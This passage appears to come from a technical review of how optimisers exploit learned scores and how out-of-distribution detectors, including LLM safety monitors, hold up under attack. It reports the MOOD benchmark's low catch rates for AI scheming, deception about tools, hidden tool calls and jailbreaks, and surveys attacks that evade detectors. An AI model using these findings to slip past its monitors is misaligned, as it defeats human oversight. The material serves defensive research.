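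For the ordinary test, the researchers trained the ensemble on one set of recordings and evaluated it on recordings made by other policies. For the exploitation test, they trained policies in the learned simulator without any penalty, took the five whose returns the simulator overestimated most, and replayed each step in the true environment to measure the prediction error. The table shows the rank correlation between four of the penalties and the true error, where 1 means the penalty ranks the steps in the same order as the true error.

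| Penalty | HalfCheetah, ordinary | HalfCheetah, exploited | Hopper, ordinary | Hopper, exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Largest disagreement between two networks | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Largest noise level predicted by any network | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

In tests on two simulated robots, the three best penalties each scored about 0.2 lower for HalfCheetah when the data came from exploitative policies, but hardly changed for Hopper. Testing on ordinary unfamiliar data can therefore overstate how well a detector works, though an oblivious optimiser doesn't always make a detector worse. Even the drop for HalfCheetah was far from the reversed rankings that direct attacks on image detectors produced.

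Lu and colleagues also tested whether the penalties respond to prediction errors or to distance from the nearest recorded state and action. When they treated the largest 10% of errors or distances as the events to detect, the ensemble standard deviation had an AUROC of 90% for prediction errors and 79% for distance. For the largest 1%, the figures were 93% and 90%.

Responding to error is an advantage in this setting, because a guard that flagged every state far from the recordings would have rejected many accurate predictions. The learned simulator's errors came in spikes, and its predictions could recover afterwards. Lu and colleagues link the weaker detection of distance to feature collapse.

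The high AUROC for rare events can be misleading, though. The ensemble standard deviation detected the largest 1% of prediction errors with an average precision of only 25%. Roughly three out of four flagged steps were false alarms, averaged over the possible thresholds.

When the penalty was part of the objective, researchers could test the result in the true environment. Lu and colleagues used the ensemble standard deviation as the penalty, with long simulated runs and one setting for all 12 tasks, and adjusted the penalty's weight automatically during training. The average score was 49.0, 43% higher than that of MOPO, an earlier method with a different penalty and settings chosen separately for each task. In one Hopper task, a search over settings kept MOPO's type of penalty but chose a weight of about 39 instead of at most 5, much longer runs and more networks, and the score rose from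 24.9 to 105.8.

This is stronger evidence for an uncertainty penalty than a low penalty value would be, because the policies had to perform well in an environment they could not exploit in the same way as the learned simulator. It also indicates that the same type of guard can fail or succeed depending on its weight and the length of the search. Engineers who can't test in the true environment may not know which to expect.

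### Failures that no training run shaped

To judge how much an optimiser weakens a detector, one needs to know how well the detector works when nothing is optimising against it. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) provides such a baseline for language models. Its benchmark, MOOD, contains seven kinds of harmful or deceptive conversation that the researchers held out of a safety classifier's training data. They tested whether OOD detectors could help the classifier catch these conversations.

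The Mahalanobis detector uses the classifier's activations at the last token of a conversation. The other main detector uses perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model trained on safe conversations predicts the text. Feng and colleagues add a multiple of a detector's value to the classifier's score. They choose the largest multiple that doesn't reduce detection of familiar harmful conversations, and set the threshold so that the monitor flags 1% of familiar safe ones. The table shows what share of each kind of failure the monitor caught with Gemma 2 9B as the base model.

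| Failure | Classifier alone | With Mahalanobis | With Mahalanobis and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Deception about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |

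On the seven unfamiliar sets, the average rises from 31.3% to 39.2%. Feng and colleagues report a rise from 38.8% to 45.7% because their average includes an eighth set, made up of familiar harmful conversations, of which the classifier alone already caught 90.8%. The improvement is useful and takes little compute. In another model family, a 1.5-billion-parameter classifier with both detectors slightly outperformed a 32-billion-parameter classifier with no detector.

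Jailbreaks are partly an exception to the lack of an optimiser, because people develop these prompts by searching for ways around a model's safety training, but that search didn't target MOOD's detectors. Excluding the jailbreaks raises the average from 28.9% to 34.1% across the remaining six sets.

Most of the failures in these six sets therefore went undetected, even though no optimiser had shaped them to evade detection. Miao and colleagues' reward-hacked answers stood out more. Optimisation that takes no account of the detector can make detection easier, because continued training pushes outputs to extremes that ordinary failures never reach. Similarly, the Mahalanobis detectors in Lorenz and colleagues' image tests caught the attack that continued past the class boundary but missed the one that stopped there. A detector that performs well against crude reward hacking may therefore miss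 a subtle failure.

The choice of activations mattered in MOOD, as it did with InfoRM. When Feng and colleagues took the last-token activations from the original pretrained model instead of the trained classifier, the reported average with the Mahalanobis detector fell from 44.8% to 39.4%, little better than the classifier alone. Training on safety labels seems to make the relevant differences easier to measure. It can also remove other differences, which the researchers suggest is why many of the unfamiliar conversations had activations similar to those of familiar ones.

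The benefit also depends on how many false alarms the operators accept. If the monitor may flag only 0.5% of familiar safe conversations, adding the Mahalanobis detector raises the reported average from 33.7% to 34.9%. At 2%, it raises the average from 44.1% to 56.3%.

These rates don't include false alarms on harmless but unfamiliar conversations. When Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, the classifier with the Mahalanobis detector flagged 98.4% of them, but only 1.8% of the insecure code. The change of language evidently altered the activations far more than a security flaw did.

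Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the detector reduced false alarms to 7.6% without changing the average detection of failures. This makes the detector much more practical, since developers can correct a class of false alarms soon after they notice it. But each correction also widens the range of activations that the detector accepts. MOOD's fixed test sets can't show whether an optimiser would find high-scoring failures in the added range.

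## Detectors hardened against an optimiser, and scores that turn cautious

Researchers have tried to harden detectors by training on attacked images, proving limits on what a small change to an image can do, adding noise, and combining several signals. Another approach removes the detector and trains the concept score to be low wherever a search is likely to end.

### Training on attacked images

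Adversarial training on familiar images alone hardens the classifier, but Borji still evaded a Mahalanobis detector on a classifier trained this way. Chen and colleagues attack unfamiliar images during training as well. Their method, ALOE, takes these from a large collection of web images and minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}} \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \big[-\log p(y \mid x+\delta)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{unfamiliar}} \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p(k \mid x+\delta)\Big]$$

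The first term trains the network to give a familiar image its correct label $y$ even under the worst alteration that the training attack finds. The second is lowest when the network gives an altered unfamiliar image the same probability for all $K$ classes. After training, the detector flags any image whose highest class probability is low. Chen and colleagues compared ALOE with versions that leave out part of the objective, attacking both familiar and unfamiliar CIFAR-10 test images with a budget of 1/255.

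| Training | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, attack | Unfamiliar images missed, attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar images, nothing altered | 98.5% | 25.1% | 100.0% |
| Altered familiar images only | 87.2% | 66.7% | 98.4% |
| Altered familiar, unaltered unfamiliar | 97.8% | 78.4% | 88.9% |
| Both altered (ALOE) | 98.3% | 91.3% | 54.0% |

ALOE barely reduces performance on unattacked images, but at a 5% false positive rate it still misses more than half of the attacked ones. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data, it misses 92%.

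In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) argued that a budget of 1/255 is too small, because people see the same picture even at 8/255. They retrained the earlier defences for the larger budget and attacked the detectors directly. One defence, OSAD, had looked strong because its designers had attacked only the classifier. Its AUROC was 81% under that attack, but 54% when the attack targeted the detector.

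Their own method, ATD, uses the activations of an adversarially trained classifier. A discriminator network learns to distinguish the activations of familiar images from those of real unfamiliar images and from artificial activations produced by a generator network. The training attacks both kinds of real image but not the generated activations. The table gives AUROC on CIFAR-10, averaged over eight unfamiliar datasets.

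| Detector | No attack | Only unfamiliar images altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, undefended vision transformer | 99.5% | 49.5% | 0.0% |
| ALOE, highest class probability | 84.3% | 53.8% | 28.7% |
| ALOE, Mahalanobis | 82.7% | 47.9% | 13.2% |
| ATD | 94.3% | 86.2% | 69.3% |

The middle column matters most for an optimiser that has to get one unfamiliar input past the detector. In that column, ALOE is close to chance, while ATD performs well even though it was attacked for 100 steps and the others for only 10. Much of ATD's robustness comes from the hardened classifier's activations. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues replaced that classifier with an ordinary one, the AUROC with both familiar and unfamiliar inputs altered fell from 69.3% to 2.9%.

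The ranking of detectors can depend on which images the attack alters. On CIFAR-100, ATOM, an earlier defence designed only for altered unfamiliar images, scores 8.5% against ATD's 55.3% when the attack alters both familiar and unfamiliar images. When only the unfamiliar images are altered, ATOM scores 72.8% against ATD's 73.9%, and it does better than ATD without an attack. A designer worried about a search that alters only unfamiliar inputs might therefore reject a suitable detector because of its score when both are altered.

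Later work uses the same approach with stronger tests. *HALO* (2025) uses a two-dimensional example to argue that a network needs attacked examples of both familiar and unfamiliar data, even where a perfect robust solution exists. *RODEO* (2025) treats one CIFAR-10 class at a time as familiar. Its average AUROC falls from 87.4% to 70.2% under a 1,000-step attack, and to 69.3% under AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks. Scores under attack vary widely by class, from 53.6% for cats to 80.0% for cars.

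*Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also reports stable results under 1,000-step attacks and AutoAttack. Raising the attack budget to 16 doubled the share of unfamiliar images the detector missed, although AUROC fell by only 6.72%. These detectors are much harder to evade than undefended ones, but evasion is still far from rare with any of them.

### Certified radii

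A failed attack does not show that a better one would also fail. A certificate proves a limit that holds for every possible change up to a stated size, called the certified radius.

In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) obtain certificates by interval arithmetic. They give each pixel a range, from $x - \epsilon$ to $x + \epsilon$, and work out the range of every unit, layer by layer. If a unit computes $2a - b$, with $a$ between 0.4 and 0.6 and $b$ between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The method takes little compute, but its ranges can be wider than necessary because it treats $a$ and $b$ as independent. If $a$ and $b$ always rise together, the true range is only 0.7 to 0.9.

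At the last layer, the ranges limit how far any logit can exceed another. If that gap is at most $g$ everywhere within the radius, then

$$\max_k p(k \mid x') \;\le\; \frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\,e^{-g}}$$

With ten classes and $g = 1$, no class can have a probability above 23%. The training method, GOOD, makes this limit small on unfamiliar images. Bitterwolf and colleagues compute a guaranteed AUROC, which assumes that every unfamiliar image reaches the highest confidence its certificate allows. In the table, GOOD-100 applies the worst-case penalty to all unfamiliar training images, and GOOD-80 applies it only to the easiest 80%. ACET uses adversarial training on unfamiliar images, without certificates. The radii are fractions of the pixel range.

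| Familiar / unfamiliar data | Radius | Training | No attack | Attack | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers / CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | Unaltered unfamiliar images | 100.0% | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| House numbers / CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | GOOD-100 | 99.7% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | Unaltered unfamiliar images | 92.4% | 11.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | ACET | 90.7% | 74.5% | 0.0% |
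| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | GOOD-80 | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | GOOD-100 | 70.0% | 54.7% | 54.2% |

The house-number result is excellent, and the classifier's accuracy stayed at 96.3%. The guarantee is much weaker on CIFAR-10. GOOD-80 is provably better than training on unaltered images, but its guaranteed AUROC is below 50%. GOOD-100 gets just above 50% but loses much of its ability to detect unattacked images. Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute this to training images that are treated as unfamiliar but show CIFAR-10 classes. Lowering confidence on those images also lowers it on familiar photographs.

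ACET did better under attack than either version of GOOD, but it has no proven guarantee. Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that such results may be too optimistic, because every unit in a layer can be inactive far from in-distribution data, so an attack has no gradient to follow. They used 500 steps, several restarts and attacks transferred from other models, and still thought they might have overestimated the robustness of some defences.

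ProoD (Meinke et al., 2022) derives its certificates from similar interval bounds. In an appendix, *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* ranks both ProoD and GOOD below adversarially trained detectors at a radius of 8/255, about three times what GOOD used for CIFAR-10.

These methods use the classifier's own confidence as the detector's value, so a certificate also limits any concept score that is a class probability. It doesn't limit logits, which can all rise together without changing the probabilities, or the output of a separate probe.

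### The median of noisy copies

Adversarial training and GOOD both require a new network. Stoica and colleagues designed ROSS for networks that engineers have already trained. It makes 25 copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and computes an existing detector's score for every copy, with high scores meaning familiar. It then takes the median score $m$ and the typical deviation $v$ from that median. The idea is that scores of unfamiliar images fluctuate more under noise. If $q$ is the 5th percentile of the median among familiar images, the final score is

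$$S = \min(q, m) + \max(0,\, m - q)\Big(1 + \frac{0.05}{v}\Big)$$

With $q = 2$ and $m = 5$, a stable image with $v = 0.05$ scores 8, while an unstable one with $v = 0.5$ scores 5.3. An image whose median is below 2 gets no bonus.

Under the formula, stability cannot affect the verdict at the usual threshold. A false positive rate of 5% puts the threshold at $q$, and $S$ exceeds $q$ exactly when $m$ does. Yet Stoica and colleagues report that, on unattacked images, adding the bonus to the median reduced the share of unfamiliar images missed from 53.8% to 45.8%, so $q$ was probably lower in their experiments than its definition implies. If engineers set $q$ as defined, an optimiser would only have to raise the median.

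Smoothing does help against attacks. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, it raised the AUROC of the distance-to-boundary detector fDBD from 17.9% to 58.8%, and that of energy from 3.2% to 51.2%. But between 82% and 94% of the altered unfamiliar images still passed, depending on the base detector. The amount of noise sets the balance, as their results for an entropy-based score show:

| Standard deviation of the noise | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 |
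|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2% | 55.7% | 18.9% |
| 0.05 | 89.6% | 66.7% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 84.7% | 71.6% | 54.3% |
| 0.25 | 58.8% | 57.2% | 50.5% |

No setting gives both good ordinary detection and useful protection at 8/255.

The main attacks followed the gradient of the base score, not of ROSS. Stoica and colleagues also tried attacking ROSS directly, using five noisy copies and a budget of 4/255, but this attack was weaker than the ordinary one by about 3 points of AUROC. They take this as a sign that the ordinary attack was close to the best available, but it shows that the search for the direct attack was poor, because an attack with full information could have returned the ordinary attack's images and done at least as well. The figures in the table are therefore upper limits on how well ROSS would do against a competent adaptive attack.

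In principle, smoothing can also provide certificates. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, a change of Euclidean length $r$ can raise the median score to at most the $\Phi(r/\sigma)$ percentile of the original noisy scores, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Changing every value of a CIFAR image by 1/255 gives $r \approx 0.22$, so with $\sigma = 0.1$ the new median could reach the old 98th or 99th percentile. At 8/255, $r$ is more than 17 standard deviations, and the bound is too close to the 100th percentile to be useful.

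### Several signals at once

A detector that combines signals should be harder to evade if suppressing one signal disturbs another. Fort's averaged detectors gained some robustness this way. Gursoy and Mansard's TriScore combines three signals from a single frozen classifier. The first is an energy score, computed after subtracting each class's average logit so that classes with usually high logits don't look more familiar than others. The second estimates how far the activation is from a change in the predicted class, by dividing the top logit's lead over the next four by how steeply that lead can shrink as the activation moves. For example, a lead of 4 that shrinks by at most 2 per unit of movement puts the boundary 2 units away. The third is how much the class probabilities change when the image is flipped or cropped. TriScore gives most weight to whichever signal is furthest outside its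 normal range.

In the main comparison, TriScore had the highest average AUROC among 15 detectors on all four ImageNet classifiers. The attacks aimed only to change the classifier's answer, so the comparison was not adaptive.

Maximising a class logit may be harder for TriScore to detect than causing a wrong answer. A higher logit lowers the energy and increases its lead over the other classes, and a large lead usually survives a flip or a crop. So all three of TriScore's signals can move towards "familiar" as the concept score rises.

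### Beyond the neighbourhood of an image

All of these defences except TriScore deal with small changes to a given image, but an optimiser of a concept score is usually not limited to small changes. GOOD's radius of 0.01 allows a CIFAR image to move by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.55, while Borji's unrecognisable images were up to 16 away from the original photographs.

More training images cannot close this gap by coverage alone. A cube of side 0.02 around a CIFAR-sized image fills about $10^{-5219}$ of the space of possible images, and 50 million such cubes, one for each unfamiliar image in GOOD's training set, fill at most $10^{-5211}$. The protection can extend beyond these cubes because networks generalise, and GOOD's certificates did hold for datasets absent from training, although each certificate has to be computed for a single image.

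Engineers also can't simply certify a much larger region, because if it contains one genuine photograph of a dog, the limit on the dog score must be at least as high as that photograph's score. Certifying the result of a search doesn't help either. It would show that nearby inputs get similar scores, but the result could still lack the property.

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, prove something about distant inputs. Their model, CCU, fits one mixture of Gaussians, $p_{\text{in}}$, to familiar images and a broader one, $p_{\text{out}}$, to a large collection of other images. It uses these densities to dilute the classifier's probability $p_f$:

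$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{p_f(k \mid x)\, p_{\text{in}}(x) + \frac{1}{K}\, p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

If the classifier is certain of one of ten classes, the diluted probability of that class is 55% when the two densities are equal. It falls to 10.9% when $p_{\text{out}}$ is 99 times the other density, just above the 10% of an even split.

Training keeps every component of $p_{\text{out}}$ at least twice as wide as any component of $p_{\text{in}}$, so the narrow Gaussians fade much faster than the broad ones far from the data. For any chosen $\eta > 0$, the theorem gives an explicit distance from the training images beyond which no class probability exceeds $(1+\eta)/K$. This bound holds in every direction and however far the optimiser moves the input, a guarantee that an ordinary ReLU network lacks.

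Meinke and Hein drew 200 images of random noise and found the largest ball around each in which CCU's confidence provably stays within 10% of an even split. They then searched the same balls for images that other detectors would accept, using 500 steps and 50 restarts. Against a single-layer Mahalanobis detector, every search on all five familiar datasets found an image that the detector scored as more familiar than the median genuine one. At most 3.5% of searches did so against ACET, and none did against CCU, as the proof guarantees. CCU's error rate on CIFAR-10 was 5.8%, compared with 5.6% for the ordinary classifier.

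The guarantee has two gaps that an optimiser could exploit. First, it covers the diluted probability but not the classifier's logits, which can still grow without limit, so the operators must optimise the probability. Second, it is weak near the data. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that CCU certified nothing useful around natural images in their setting, and an attack of size 0.01 cut its AUROC from 93.0% to 23.3% with CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data. CCU would keep an optimiser fairly close to familiar images, but the optimiser could still find inputs there with misleadingly high confidence.

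### Lowering the score where searches end

CCU alters the score instead of flagging an input afterwards. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) does the same for design problems, such as finding a protein or a robot body with the highest measured performance. Engineers have a fixed set of designs $x$ with measured values $y$. They train a network $s(x)$ to predict the value, then search for the design with the highest prediction. With an ordinary network, the search tends to lead to designs whose values the network overestimates.

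The remedy is to run the search during training and lower the predictions wherever it ends. From each known design, the method takes 50 gradient steps that increase $s$. Let $D$ be the distribution of known designs and $\mu$ the distribution of end points. The network then minimises

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D}\big[(s(x) - y)^2\big] + \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu}[s(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[s(x)]\Big)$$

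The first term fits the measurements. The second pushes the predictions down at the end points and up at the known designs, and the upward push stops the network from lowering its predictions everywhere. Training recomputes the end points as $s$ changes, so it can also find and lower overestimates that appear later.

The effect is easiest to see if the network could choose each prediction freely. Holding $\mu$ fixed and setting the derivative at a known design to zero gives

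$$s(x) = y + \alpha - \alpha\,\frac{\mu(x)}{D(x)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, a design that the search never reaches gets a prediction 0.5 above its measured value. If the search ends at a design as often as that design occurs in the data, the prediction is correct, and if it ends there three times as often, the prediction is 1 too low. Where there are no data, the formula lets the prediction fall without limit, but a real network links the predictions for similar designs, which stops the fall.

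Trabucco and colleagues prove that, for large enough $\alpha$, the average prediction at the end points is no higher than the average true value there. The proof assumes a simplified model of how networks learn and limits how fast the functions can change. The guarantee is only about the average, so individual designs can still be overestimated, and an optimiser that picks the highest prediction would favour those. It also covers only the kind of search used in training, so the final search takes the same 50 steps. A longer search, or one that moves by mutation instead of gradients, could end where training never lowered the score.

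On seven design problems, the method had a normalised average score of 0.985, compared with 0.750 for plain gradient ascent and 0.852 for gradient ascent on the average of several networks. It was the only method that beat the best known design on every continuous problem. On one of these, the shape of a four-legged "ant" robot, plain ascent's best result scored 0.293, although the data already contained a design that scored 0.565.

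The results also compare the cautious score with CbAS, an earlier method that uses a generative model to keep the search near known designs. When the design was a robot controller with 5,126 numbers, CbAS scored 0.14, while the best known controller scored 1.0. The cautious score beat every earlier method on this task by a factor of more than 1.3. Trabucco and colleagues suggest that modelling the whole range of valid designs is harder than correcting the score where a search goes. The difficulty of modelling a whole range also causes many problems with activation densities.

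The scoring was generous, however. Each method proposed 128 designs, and the researchers reported the best true value among them. This suits a laboratory that can build and test all 128, but it doesn't show that the design with the highest prediction was good, which is what matters to someone who has only the learned score.

### What caution costs

The conservative term lowers the prediction wherever the search ends, whether or not that prediction was wrong. Suppose the best known design has a value of 6, and the network predicts 9 for two new designs whose true values are 9 and 2. The two can't be told apart from the data. If training lowers both predictions to 5, the search returns the known design, which avoids the overestimated design but also misses the better one.

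A search depends only on how designs rank, so a low prediction does no harm by itself. If training lowered both predictions to 7, the new designs would still outrank the known one, and the search would be as exposed to the exploit as before. Caution therefore protects the search only by placing some unfamiliar designs below familiar ones in the ranking. This helps when most unfamiliar designs with high predictions are bad, but it defeats the purpose of searching when the best solutions are themselves unusual. Trabucco and colleagues note that if $\alpha$ is too large, the search never leaves the known designs.

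They set $\alpha$ automatically by limiting how far the average prediction at the end points may exceed the average at the known designs. After rescaling the values, they use a limit of 0.5 for all continuous problems and 2.0 for all discrete ones. Using the same limit for every problem of a type avoids tuning on true values that engineers don't have, but it can't account for how much better the undiscovered designs are in a particular problem.

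In one of the seven problems, which was to find an eight-letter DNA sequence that binds strongly to a given protein, caution may have made the result slightly worse. Plain gradient ascent reached 0.977 and optimising the cautious score reached 0.945, while the best known sequence had 0.439. The two methods differ by only about one standard deviation, but ordinary optimisation worked well here and caution brought no benefit. Only 65,536 eight-letter sequences are possible, so a search has far fewer nonsensical candidates to find than it has among controllers with thousands of numbers.

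New measurements can reduce this drawback. In the formula above, testing designs where the search ends raises $D(x)$ there, which shrinks the penalty and pulls the prediction towards the measured value. The scores can then distinguish good designs from bad ones. But conservative training is meant for problems where such tests are expensive or dangerous, and engineers have the least evidence about how cautious to be on those problems.
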